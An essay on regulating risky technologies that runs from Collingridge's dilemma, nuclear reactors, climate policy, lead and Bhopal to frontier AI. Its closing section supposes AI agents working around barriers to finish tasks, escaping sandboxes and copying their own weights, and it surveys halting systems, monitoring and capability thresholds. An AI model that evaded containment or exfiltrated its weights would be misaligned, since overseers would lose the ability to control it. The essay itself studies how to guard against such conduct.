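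Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how companies designed cars and how people used them, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of leaded gasoline. Today everyone can see the harms, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition, under which a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo that damage quickly and at little expense.

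### Marks of a correctable technology

Collingridge looked for four signs that a technology would be hard to correct: a long lead time, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise buildings, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. A correctable technology has the opposite features. If its units are small and quick to build, owners can see how the first ones perform before ordering many more, and can abandon a bad design without losing much money.

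Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" that can hide planners' mistakes from them. Electricity planners may forecast high demand and build large power stations just in case. Consumers then use more power because it is plentiful, so the forecast appears to have been right.

Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some forecast of the harm. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring smog, because nobody expected smog. The money would also be wasted if future mistakes turned out to be rare or trivial. He concludes that developers should include some correctable options among those they pursue, but need not require every option to be correctable.

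This is a good objection to a general rule, but it matters less for the hazards that Morone and Woodhouse studied. Regulators could not predict how a reactor would fail, but they knew roughly how bad the worst failure might be. Croy accepts that this kind of knowledge can justify slow development and spending on correctability.

### Why reactors were hard to correct

American reactors had all four of Collingridge's warning signs. The plants that utilities ordered in the mid-1960s were very large and expensive, took years to build, and needed facilities for enriching fuel and storing waste.

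The first large orders also misled buyers about cost. Manufacturers sold some early plants for a fixed price, including a 650-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, in December 1963. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) reports that two manufacturers lost heavily on fourteen such plants. But the low prices led other utilities to underestimate what a reactor would cost, and many ordered plants without a fixed price. Utilities had ordered most of the plants the country has today before the real construction and operating costs of the earliest commercial plants were available, so the industry in effect expanded before seeing the results of its trial. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* likewise argues that the United States pushed the technology too quickly.

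Morone and Woodhouse (1989), in *The Demise of Nuclear Energy?*, asked why the American political system had failed to modify a multibillion-dollar program that was becoming politically unacceptable. Their explanation was that the system lacked institutions to guide decisions about complex technologies. Nobody had thoroughly debated the program's strategies, so its decisions did not necessarily reflect the best information available. They concluded that the public would not have lost confidence in nuclear power if the early decisions about safety had been different. The book's synopsis at the bookseller Powell's lists the results as widespread fear, huge financial losses, an unworkable regulatory system and a virtual ban on new reactors.

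Nobody can test the claim about public confidence, but France's experience gives it some support. The French built many water-cooled reactors and avoided much of the American trouble, so size and cost alone cannot explain what went wrong in the United States.

The 1989 book also complicates the praise in *Averting Catastrophe* for nuclear regulators, who had protected the public from accidents but had not kept the technology easy to change. Some later safety measures made it even harder to change. Cato Institute's *Next Nuclear Renaissance* (2025) explains that designers added devices to catch a melted core and stronger shells to withstand an aircraft impact, which tended to make reactors larger and more complex. Safety also takes a lot of labor. According to The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*, the Diablo Canyon plant in California needs more than seven times as many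 employees and consultants as a fossil-fuel plant of similar output.

### Which risks escape the dilemma

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues that the dilemma is real but less severe than Collingridge believed. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016), he separates what regulators know about a risk from their power to control it, and sorts past cases into six types.

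| Type of risk | What regulators know | Their power to control it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology that does harm in a familiar way | Enough to act | Industry resists, but controls usually catch up | Pollution from burning fuel |
| Complex system with precautions built in | Little at first | Strong | Reactors, airliners |
| Danger created by research itself | Very little | Strong | Gene splicing, particle colliders |
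| Newly discovered way of doing harm | Little, and scientists disagree | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | Smog, CFCs |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Little | Difficult, because officials must control behavior | Smartphones, climate engineering |
| Loosely defined technology | Little | Rules easily miss their target | Nanotechnology, synthetic biology, AI |

Parson thinks society has managed the first three types fairly well and has had more difficulty with the others. The effects of a new technology can be predictable. For example, engineers can often predict what a new factory will emit, and they know what those substances do. Regulators have more trouble when scientists discover that something already in wide use causes harm in a way nobody had suspected.

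Parson considers nuclear power a success, although Collingridge had treated it as the clearest example of the dilemma. Reactors are few, competent organizations run them, and nearly everyone agrees that they need strict controls. Both judgments can be right, because Parson counts deaths, whereas Collingridge asked how hard it would be to change course.

The death count is also uncertain. Parson estimates that Chernobyl will have killed about 4,000 people, compared with 13,200 deaths from American coal plants in 2010. He calculates that the United States could replace its coal plants with Soviet-style reactors, suffer as many as three Chernobyls a year and still save lives. But The New Atlantis cites an estimate of at least 27,000 cancer deaths from Chernobyl, and by that figure one such accident a year would kill more people than the coal plants.

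Parson is more cautious about dangerous research. Biologists and physicists assessed the risks and went ahead. No disaster followed, but he admits they may simply have been lucky.

For the harder types of risk, Parson recommends acting earlier and on weaker evidence, with rules that officials can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn. This is close to what Morone and Woodhouse proposed. Parson acknowledges that his approach would shift some power from elected bodies to experts.

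### When a small trial helps

A small trial is the obvious way to learn about a technology before anyone relies on it. Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to reveal any harm from the technology.

Suppose a company could use a technology for two periods, with a benefit *B* in each period at full scale. The technology has a hidden hazard with probability *p*, and the hazard would cause a one-time, irreversible loss *L* at full scale. The company can deploy the technology fully immediately, or run a trial at a fraction *s* of full scale in the first period. If the hazard exists, the trial causes a loss of *sL* and detects the hazard with probability *d*. After a trial, the company deploys fully in the second period unless it has detected the hazard.

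The expected values are:

- **Immediate deployment:** 2*B* − *pL*
- **Trial:** *sB* + (1 − *pd*)*B* − *pL*(*s* + 1 − *d*)

The trial is therefore better than immediate deployment when

*pL*(*d* − *s*) > *B*(1 − *s* + *pd*).

The left side is the expected loss that the trial prevents, minus the harm the trial itself causes. The right side is the benefit the company gives up by starting small and by abandoning the technology if it detects the hazard.

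The table uses *B* = 10, *p* = 0.05, *L* = 500 and *s* = 0.05.

| Policy | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy at once | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| Trial that detects the hazard 80% of the time | 10.1 | 6.25 | 3.85 |
| Trial that detects the hazard 30% of the time | 10.35 | 18.75 | −8.4 |

The trial with good detection is the best choice. The trial with poor detection is the worst, and does worse than deploying immediately because the company gives up most of a period's benefits and usually misses the hazard anyway. With these numbers, a trial must detect the hazard at least 44 percent of the time to beat immediate deployment, and at least 65 percent to beat never deploying.

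Most of the average loss from the poor trial comes from the decision that follows it. If the trial finds nothing, the probability that the hazard exists falls from 5 percent to about 3.6 percent. But full deployment in the second period is worthwhile only if the probability is below 2 percent, since the benefit is 10 and the possible loss is 500. If the company stopped after the poor trial whatever it found, it would lose 0.75 on average. It loses 8.4 because it goes ahead with full deployment when the trial finds nothing.

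A smaller trial limits the harm but can make it less likely to be detected. Suppose a product injures one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 users has about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one injury. If the injury takes twenty years to appear, a two-year trial will miss it however many people take part.

### Models of learning and irreversible harm

Economists have studied similar choices with more general models. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. A company privately learns which as it develops the technology, and the development is irreversible. The company wants to develop the technology further than the regulator does, perhaps because it would bear only part of the harm. The regulator does not know what the company will learn, so she looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

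Under the best rule, the company pays a fixed fee to take part, faces no further tax as it develops the technology, and must stop at a hard limit. Below the limit, the company stops if it becomes pessimistic enough, and the regulator would then want it to stop too. The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". As time passes without a disaster, the company may become confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. They prove that without a hard limit, the result for society can be arbitrarily bad.

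The two-period example can also produce weak optimism. Suppose the company would bear only 40 percent of the loss. After the poor trial finds nothing, the company expects full deployment to bring a benefit of 10 and a loss to itself of about 7, so it goes ahead, even though the expected loss to society is about 18.

In the 2024 model, the company learns only by developing the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also allows for learning by waiting. People learn by doing when they use a technology on a larger scale, and by waiting when they find out more over time about its effects at the present scale. Expanding use risks irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits.

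One recommended policy is an "adaptive speed limit" on how far a company may expand a technology. The regulator works out how far she would expand it at each date if she controlled it herself, using only what she knows. She makes that the maximum and revises it as she learns more. The company may go more slowly, and if it does, society is at least as well off as it would be if the regulator had chosen the pace.

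Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company learns and however its interests differ from society's. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, it is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. She therefore does not have to commit to it in advance. They add that a slower pace can give people time to develop safeguards.

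In the two-period example, this regulator would allow the good trial and then permit full deployment if it found nothing. She would not allow the poor trial, because finding nothing in it would not justify going further.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman had earlier studied regulation when people learn only by waiting. In their model, as Koh and Sanguanmoo describe it, everyone shares the same information, and it arrives at a rate that nobody's decisions affect, so a trial would reveal nothing that waiting would not. Joshua Gans instead assumed that people learn only if someone adopts the technology, so a complete ban would end the learning. The two assumptions lead to nearly opposite advice, and a regulator may not know which is closer to the truth.

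All these models require a starting estimate of the danger, and a small change in it can reverse the advice. If the probability of the hazard in the two-period example were 1 percent instead of 5, immediate deployment would be worth 15 and the good trial only about 9. Regulators of a new technology may have no way to tell 1 percent from 5. The speed limit works only if a regulator can also measure the technology's scale and make everyone obey the limit.

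### Climate change

Nobody had that power over greenhouse gases, and, as with CFCs, a small trial was impossible. In 1957 two scientists called humanity's carbon dioxide emissions a "large-scale geophysical experiment".

Scientists diagnosed the problem of global warming well. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by about 6°C. Morone and Woodhouse describe how later researchers divided the problem into smaller parts and studied them with competing methods, while official committees combined the results. In 1983 the National Research Council estimated a 50 percent chance that atmospheric carbon dioxide would double by 2065. By 1984 the US government was spending about $20 million a year on the research.

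Morone and Woodhouse give several reasons why protection did not follow:

- **Some regions expected to gain.** Warming might make the northern Soviet Union more fertile, for example, so governments had different interests in stopping it.
- **The forecasts were too broad to guide policy.** Scientists expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to cause between 1.5 and 4.5°C of warming. Most policy makers might accept the lower figure but would probably find the higher one intolerable. Research between 1979 and 1985 hardly narrowed the range, although scientists probably did three times as much work in those years as in all the years before.
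- **Research had no clear priorities.** The National Research Council listed about a hundred desirable topics without identifying the few that mattered most to a decision.
- **Action looked too expensive.** Modern economies ran on fossil fuels. An EPA model suggested that even a worldwide tax of 52 percent on coal and 41 percent on oil, with higher rates on synthetic fuels, would cut carbon dioxide emissions by only 18 percent by 2050.

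They thought analysts had been too quick to conclude that the cost was too high. Few had looked for combinations of cheaper measures, although researchers at Stanford and MIT calculated in 1984 that replacing just 1 percent of fossil fuel use a year with other existing technologies would greatly reduce the warming at reasonable cost.

In 1983 the National Research Council recommended more monitoring of global warming but no immediate action. Two years later, other researchers pointed out that most of the warming from trace gases already in the air had probably not happened yet. Governments that waited for clear evidence of warming would therefore commit themselves to more of it. In terms of the two-period example, monitoring would probably detect the hazard too late to prevent much of the loss.

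Governments eventually agreed to act, in a 1992 framework treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, before scientists had narrowed the forecasts. In 2015, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, still gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. It narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021, but global emissions from fossil fuels reached a record high in 2024. Uncertainty was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than Morone and Woodhouse believed. Parson blames economic and ideological interests, which he says manufactured most of the apparent scientific controversy.

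Morone and Woodhouse were more accurate about the search for cheaper options. The cost of solar power fell by about 90 percent during the 2010s and early 2020s. Solar panels are also small and quick to install, so a utility that buys a poor design can correct its mistake far more easily than one that orders the wrong reactor.

The Paris Agreement asks governments to submit new targets every five years, but each country chooses its own. Its parties cannot vote to tighten one another's limits, as parties to the ozone treaty can. In January 2026 the United States left the agreement for the second time.

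## Whether the strategies explain the record

Climate change cannot show whether the strategies work. No country had taken precautions against it when the book appeared, and Morone and Woodhouse expected no actual harm for at least half a century. Their case has to rest on the other hazards:

1. The technologies could have caused a catastrophe.
2. None occurred in the United States.
3. Regulators used the strategies, at least in part.
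4. So the strategies deserve part of the credit.

In their conclusion, Morone and Woodhouse claimed only "a reasonably reliable system for discovering and analyzing potential catastrophes". They listed luck among the rival explanations but did not test it, so their book is better evidence that regulators behaved sensibly than that this prevented disasters.

### Hazards that regulators neglected

The argument would be stronger if the hazards that regulators neglected had turned out badly, but by the book's own account, two of them did not. American companies put hundreds of billions of pounds of chemicals into the environment when scientists knew almost nothing about the effects. Until the 1970s, state and federal laws made no special provision for toxic waste, and nobody had to test for underground contamination or monitor the dumps. Morone and Woodhouse still thought cleanup had a good chance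 of keeping the damage below catastrophic levels, and they credited the resilience of the ecosystem.

If nature absorbed these errors, it may also have absorbed errors that regulators thought they had prevented. The sociologist Barry Turner had warned, in a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, that even successful strategies depend on luck and "the munificence of the environment". Gene splicing may never have been dangerous, in which case there was no catastrophe for the strategies to avert.

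### What a clean record proves

A calculation shows how much of the reactor record luck could explain. Suppose every reactor has the same yearly chance *r* of a large release of radioactive material, and that each year is independent. The chance of no release in *N* reactor-years is (1 − *r*)^*N*, or approximately *e*^(−*rN*), which falls to 5 percent when *rN* is about 3. A clean record therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3/*N*.

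American power reactors had run for roughly 1,000 reactor-years by the end of 1986, and for roughly 5,000 by 2026.

| Reactor-years without a large release | Highest yearly rate per reactor still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (about 1986) | 1 in 333 |
| 5,000 (about 2026) | 1 in 1,667 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

At a rate of 1 in 333 reactor-years, a hundred reactors would have a large release about once every three years. The NRC's safety goals are far stricter, allowing about one death in 10,000 years among two hundred close neighbors of a reactor. The agency's 1986 policy also proposed a guideline of one large release in a million reactor-years, which was 3,000 times stricter than anyone could then demonstrate from the record.

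Morone and Woodhouse made much the same point against the safety goals but did not apply it to their own argument. The calculation also gives the record too much weight because it treats all reactors as alike, when many of the largest had been running for only a few years in 1986.

A clean record can still shift the odds a little. Suppose reactors built without the strategies would have a large release once in 1,000 reactor-years, and reactors built with them once in 100,000. The chance of a clean record over 1,000 reactor-years would be 37 percent without the strategies and 99 percent with them. Someone who began with even odds that the strategies worked this well should raise the probability to 73 percent. But if reactors without the strategies would have had a release only once in 10,000 reactor-years, the clean record would raise it only to 52 percent. The record is informative only if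 reactors without the strategies would have been very dangerous. Nobody knew how dangerous they would have been.

Single accidents are better evidence, because investigators can see what kept them from getting worse. At Three Mile Island, they can credit the containment building whatever the overall accident rate, but the pressure vessel survived largely by luck. Regulators of CFCs have similarly direct evidence, because chemists know how chlorine destroys ozone and can measure how much chlorine is in the air.

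### Lead, asbestos and the definition of catastrophe

Whether the United States has avoided technological catastrophe depends on what counts as one. Morone and Woodhouse looked for threats that could kill thousands of people a year. The sociologist Charles Perrow set a lower threshold in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which concerns technologies able to kill "hundreds of people in one blow", as Ohio University's *Book Review* quotes him. The United States had already met that threshold in 1947, when a cargo of ammonium nitrate fertilizer exploded at Texas City, Texas, and killed more than 500 people.

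The country may have failed the stricter test too. Morone and Woodhouse reported that chemicals at work and in consumer products, together with air and water pollution, caused 4 to 10 percent of cancer deaths. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, gives a death rate and population for 1980 that imply about 414,000 cancer deaths that year. The chemicals and pollution would then have killed between 17,000 and 41,000 Americans a year.

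Morone and Woodhouse did not call this a catastrophe, because much of it came from asbestos, mining, welding, woodworking and coke ovens. That is a fair defense of synthetic chemicals, but a weaker one of the claim in their preface that risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophes.

Asbestos meets their definition. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 2,597 American deaths in 2015 from mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos. That figure leaves out the lung cancers asbestos causes, which are more numerous. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to asbestos exposure at work.

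Lead in gasoline probably did even more damage. Five workers who made the additive died at a New Jersey refinery in 1924, but a federal committee found no good grounds for a ban. The United States began phasing out leaded gasoline only in the 1970s and finished doing so for cars in 1996. In 2018 Bruce Lanphear and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Public Health* that lead exposure accounted for about 412,000 American deaths a year, mostly from heart disease and other illnesses that have many causes. They had followed about 14,000 adults whose blood was tested between 1988 and 1994.

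Their estimate covers lead from paint, pipes and other sources as well as gasoline, and some of the deaths it includes may have had other causes. But even if gasoline caused only a twentieth of the estimated deaths, it would have killed about 20,000 people a year. The World Health Organization attributes more than 1.5 million deaths worldwide in 2021 to lead.

Morone and Woodhouse mentioned lead and asbestos but did not make either a case study. Both count against the claim that the United States had avoided catastrophe, but not against the strategies, because companies sold both for decades before regulators required strict precautions or proof of safety. Morone and Woodhouse needed such examples of neglected hazards that turned out badly to support their argument.

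### Bhopal and the missing failures

The book's sample covers five hazards in one country and includes no disasters. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged that comparing countries would have required a different study. The Christian Science Monitor's January 1987 review, *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks*, described the book as "mostly a handbook" of fairly limited scope and depth, though with some helpful insights. It also raised the question of how nations would control a hazard that crossed borders. The review's list of the five strategies left out protection against the worst outcome, on which the others depend.

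A study that includes no failures cannot show whether the places that had disasters used the same strategies. Bhopal was the obvious failure to include, since the plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of an American company. Morone and Woodhouse discussed it only in their last chapter. They argued that there were as many errors at Bhopal as at Three Mile Island, but that the Three Mile Island reactor had systems to prevent serious harm. By their own account, the Bhopal plant had safety systems too.

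| Safeguard at Bhopal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cooling unit on the storage tank | Somebody had switched it off, apparently to save money |
| Pressure gauges | Workers ignored them because they often malfunctioned |
| Spare tank for the chemical | It was already full |
| Water spray to neutralize the gas | The pumps were too small |
| Equipment to burn off the gas | It was out for repair, and could handle only small leaks anyway |
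| Buses to evacuate neighbors | Workers fled without using them |

The plant also kept its tank 75 percent full, although Union Carbide's rules set 50 percent as the desirable level. A supervisor who heard about the leak waited to act for about an hour, until after a tea break.

Bhopal shows that a plant can have several layers of protection on paper and lose them all through neglect. The containment building at Three Mile Island, by contrast, did not need anyone to switch it on. The comparison is stronger evidence for barriers that work without human action than for the strategies as a whole.

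Morone and Woodhouse wrote that the Bhopal disaster killed at least 2,000 people and injured nearly 200,000. Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that more than 7,000 people died within days and another 15,000 in later years. In 2010 the Indian government put the deaths at 5,295.

American plants were not obviously immune. In 1985 a smaller accident at Institute, West Virginia, exposed "failures in management, operations, and equipment", according to a source quoted in the book. Morone and Woodhouse concluded that chemical manufacturing needed more government attention and conceded that regulators might have overlooked whole categories of risk.

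### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow thought that some technologies would have serious accidents however well people managed them. In his theory, these systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the system's design, not because they happen often. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him as writing of Three Mile Island that "the system caused the accident, not the operators."

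Collins's *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* explains that, on this view, better management cannot remove the risk, and more safeguards may increase it by making the system more complex. For example, at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow preferred to reduce the harm an accident could do, and he would have banned technologies whose possible harm was too great, such as nuclear power. He returned to the subject in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), which American Scientist (2008) describes as a set of suggestions for making the United States less vulnerable to disasters.

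The American nuclear record does not refute Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. The theory predicts accidents, only some of which become catastrophes, and 1,000 reactor-years were too few to reveal a rare catastrophe. Fukushima also showed how several safeguards can fail at once.

But Perrow's theory is hard to test, because neither an accident nor a decade without one would contradict it. Management also seems to matter more than he allowed. Unplanned shutdowns at American reactors fell sharply, although the reactors did not become much simpler. Todd LaPorte and other scholars of "high reliability organizations" have studied groups, such as air traffic controllers, that run dangerous systems with very few errors. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) objects that these scholars' conclusions are of limited use for complex,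 high-risk systems. Yet one of its authors, the systems engineer Nancy Leveson, is more confident than Perrow that engineers can deal with the features he described.

*Averting Catastrophe* does not list Perrow in its index, although his book had come out two years earlier. It comes closest to answering him when it advises changing a dangerous problem until people can survive their mistakes. Perrow wanted something similar, so the two books disagree less about containment than about the backups and emergency systems that regulators relied on after 1967. Morone and Woodhouse thought these systems could make a reactor safe enough to keep learning from, but Perrow thought every addition created new ways to fail.

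### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

Aaron Wildavsky thought that regulators were already too cautious. He knew the book well, since he had encouraged Morone and Woodhouse when the project was in difficulty. On April 1, 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, defended nuclear power against demands for a guarantee of safety. His argument ran as follows:

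1. People learn by making errors and correcting them. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve with use.
2. A rule that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error would therefore stop almost everything new. The steam engine would not have survived it.
3. The harms that might occur are endless, so preventing all of them uses up resources that people will need when something unexpected happens.
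4. Small firms cannot afford such precautions, so large organizations take over and everyone comes to depend on the same few technologies. An unexpected failure is then more likely to be catastrophic.

Wildavsky called prevention "anticipation", and the ability to recover from the unexpected "resilience". He wanted society to balance the two by guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they appeared. He also wanted several sources of energy, so that the failure of one would not cripple the country.

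This is closer to intelligent trial and error than it sounds. Morone and Woodhouse also rejected the attempt to prevent every error, and they cited Wildavsky's advice that the NRC should order fewer design changes. Wildavsky differed from them over caution. He argued that risk assessors already weigh how likely an outcome is against how bad it would be, so if they then add "let's be conservative", they count their fear twice. This is a good objection when assessors know the probabilities, but when they don't, a temporary precaution gives them time to find out.

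Wildavsky later offered his own explanation for good safety records, that wealth makes people safer. Wildavsky and Wildavsky quote an estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Their figures show the American death rate falling from about 1,622 per 100,000 people in the early 1900s to 840 in 2003. Deaths from tuberculosis fell from 185 per 100,000 to 0.3.

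Wealth must explain part of this, because it pays for food, medicine and repairs. But rich countries also regulate more, so the figures cannot be used to separate the effects of income and regulation. Some gains, such as the near disappearance of typhoid, owed much to clean water, which governments supplied to prevent disease. General wealth also does not explain why the radioactive material stayed inside the building at Three Mile Island.

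In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky granted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he still thought resilience was usually better. The book includes a chapter on whether adding safety devices makes nuclear plants safer, which both he and Perrow doubted. A Cato Institute review called his distinction between anticipation and resilience commonplace among people who manage risks, and criticized him for neglecting improved drugs and diagnostics, which would have strengthened his case against exhaustive testing.

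Wildavsky and his son argued that anticipation requires knowing what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it. A rule aimed at one particular failure does require that knowledge, but to design containment, engineers need to know only how bad an accident could get.

Lead is a harder case for Wildavsky's side. The United States was among the richest countries in the world throughout the seventy years Americans burned leaded gasoline, but for most of that time too few people in power accepted that it was an error, so the country did not use its wealth to correct it.

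## Worst-case protection in frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI models (general-purpose models that are among the most capable yet built) have been quicker to name the harms they fear than officials were to accept that leaded gasoline was harmful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is similar in scale to Morone and Woodhouse's threshold.

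But AI developers must plan for deliberate misuse as well as accidents. AI accidents also differ from reactor meltdowns. Unlike a melting core, an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out long tasks) may work out a way around a barrier simply because the barrier keeps it from finishing a task.

The three new rules below translate the first two strategies, protection and caution, into terms a regulator of frontier models could adopt.

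1. The developer names the worst credible outcomes. Before training a model, it publishes a list of the severe harms the model could cause, through misuse or through its own actions, and the regulator can add to the list.
2. At least one protection must hold even if the model misbehaves. The developer assumes that its efforts to make the model follow instructions have failed, and shows what would still limit the damage.
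3. The developer carries the burden of proof three times: before training, before its employees use the model, and before release. Evidence that was good enough at one stage does not settle the next.

The second rule is needed because the first rule's list will be incomplete. A regulator could assume that an AI will misbehave and not have to predict why, just as regulators assumed a melted core in the 1962 rule on reactor sites.

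The three stages need separate proof because the exposure changes. During training, developers know least about how a model will behave. Employees then give it access to the company's systems, and after release, strangers can try to misuse it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that earlier tests had not caught but that appeared during limited internal use of one model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

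OpenAI already works in similar stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI carries out these reviews itself, whereas under the third rule an outsider would judge the evidence.

### The five points of intervention

The five points at which reactor regulators could interrupt an accident all have counterparts in AI.

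| Point of intervention | Counterpart in frontier AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | Halt a training run, or never start it | Does nothing about models that already exist |
| Limit or selectively ban | Restrict who may use a model, or withhold its most dangerous abilities | Blocks some legitimate users, and fails if somebody steals the model |
| Stop errors from becoming hazards | Train the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitor it so that harmful actions can be interrupted | Some requests and actions will get through |
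| Contain | Run the model in an isolated computing environment, or "sandbox" | A capable agent may find a way out |
| Mitigate | Strengthen outside defenses, for example by repairing vulnerable software | Other organizations have to do the work |

Halting is the only one of these that needs no knowledge of what the model might do, but it has to work quickly. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI has a central system that can stop any research task within 35 seconds. If that system breaks down, it blocks all requests to the models until it is working again, so they do not run unsupervised. OpenAI had applied the system to its frontier research and was extending it to the rest of its research.

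Developers can halt or restrict a model only if they control every copy. A model consists of numbers called weights, which anyone with enough computing power can run. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, just as nobody could recall CFCs from the air. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that in October 2026, American security agencies advised developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy its own weights.

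Developers have concentrated on the middle of the table. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey, covers five practices: filtering training data, further training to make the model safer, monitoring, access controls, and testing before release. It doesn't cover isolation, which is reasonable in a survey of misuse because the danger comes from the people using the model. Isolation matters much more when the danger comes from the model's own actions.

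### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. For cyberattacks, OpenAI has two:

- High: the model can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using flaws nobody knew about, or can give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.
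- Critical: the model can do this across many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared early versions of their policies and OpenAI's. Each policy set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate, and provided for tests during training and before and after deployment. But companies can withdraw such promises. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI still says that it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

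Thresholds let a developer act on a model's abilities before the model does any harm. But they work only if tests reveal those abilities, and a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI responded to this problem by planning as though each new model could reach the High level. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a coming model called Astra, and it tightened its controls before it had finished testing. OpenAI was right to treat uncertainty as a reason against going ahead.

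The company still sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies set common hazard levels instead, each with its own required safeguards. It is based on how the government already classifies nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. It also resembles the graded containment of the 1976 rules on gene splicing, except that biologists could match an experiment to a level by looking at the organism, and nobody can tell from a model's design what it is able to do.

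### What the law required in December 2026

Binding law covered release more fully than training, and even at release it mostly demanded information.

| Rule | Legal force | Before training or internal use | By the time of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding for models with "systemic risk" | Notify the European Commission once a model is due to pass a set amount of training computation | Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its systemic risks |
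| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a recognized way of complying with the act | Keep a safety framework and assess risks during development | Send the Commission a report on the model and its safeguards |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding | Large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Publish a report on the model |
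| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, but not in effect until January 1, 2027 | None yet | None yet |
| American agencies' practices for training incidents | Voluntary | Start or resume a run only if senior leaders accept the risk | The same, for deployment |

California's law has been in effect since January 1, 2026, according to the website TensorFeed. It sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI does, covering a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It also gives some company promises legal force, since a large developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. That fine is small for companies with revenues in the tens of billions, and each developer writes its own framework.

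Neither the European nor the Californian law requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it would usually do so after release. The AI laws are therefore closer to the early screening of new industrial chemicals than to reactor licensing or the 1976 rules on gene splicing.

Companies and regulators agree that the law does not cover everything. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes the company's legal duties and explains that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. The procedures in the *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, when the risk is that a model will evade oversight.

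### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) reported that experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra that month but restricted its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems.

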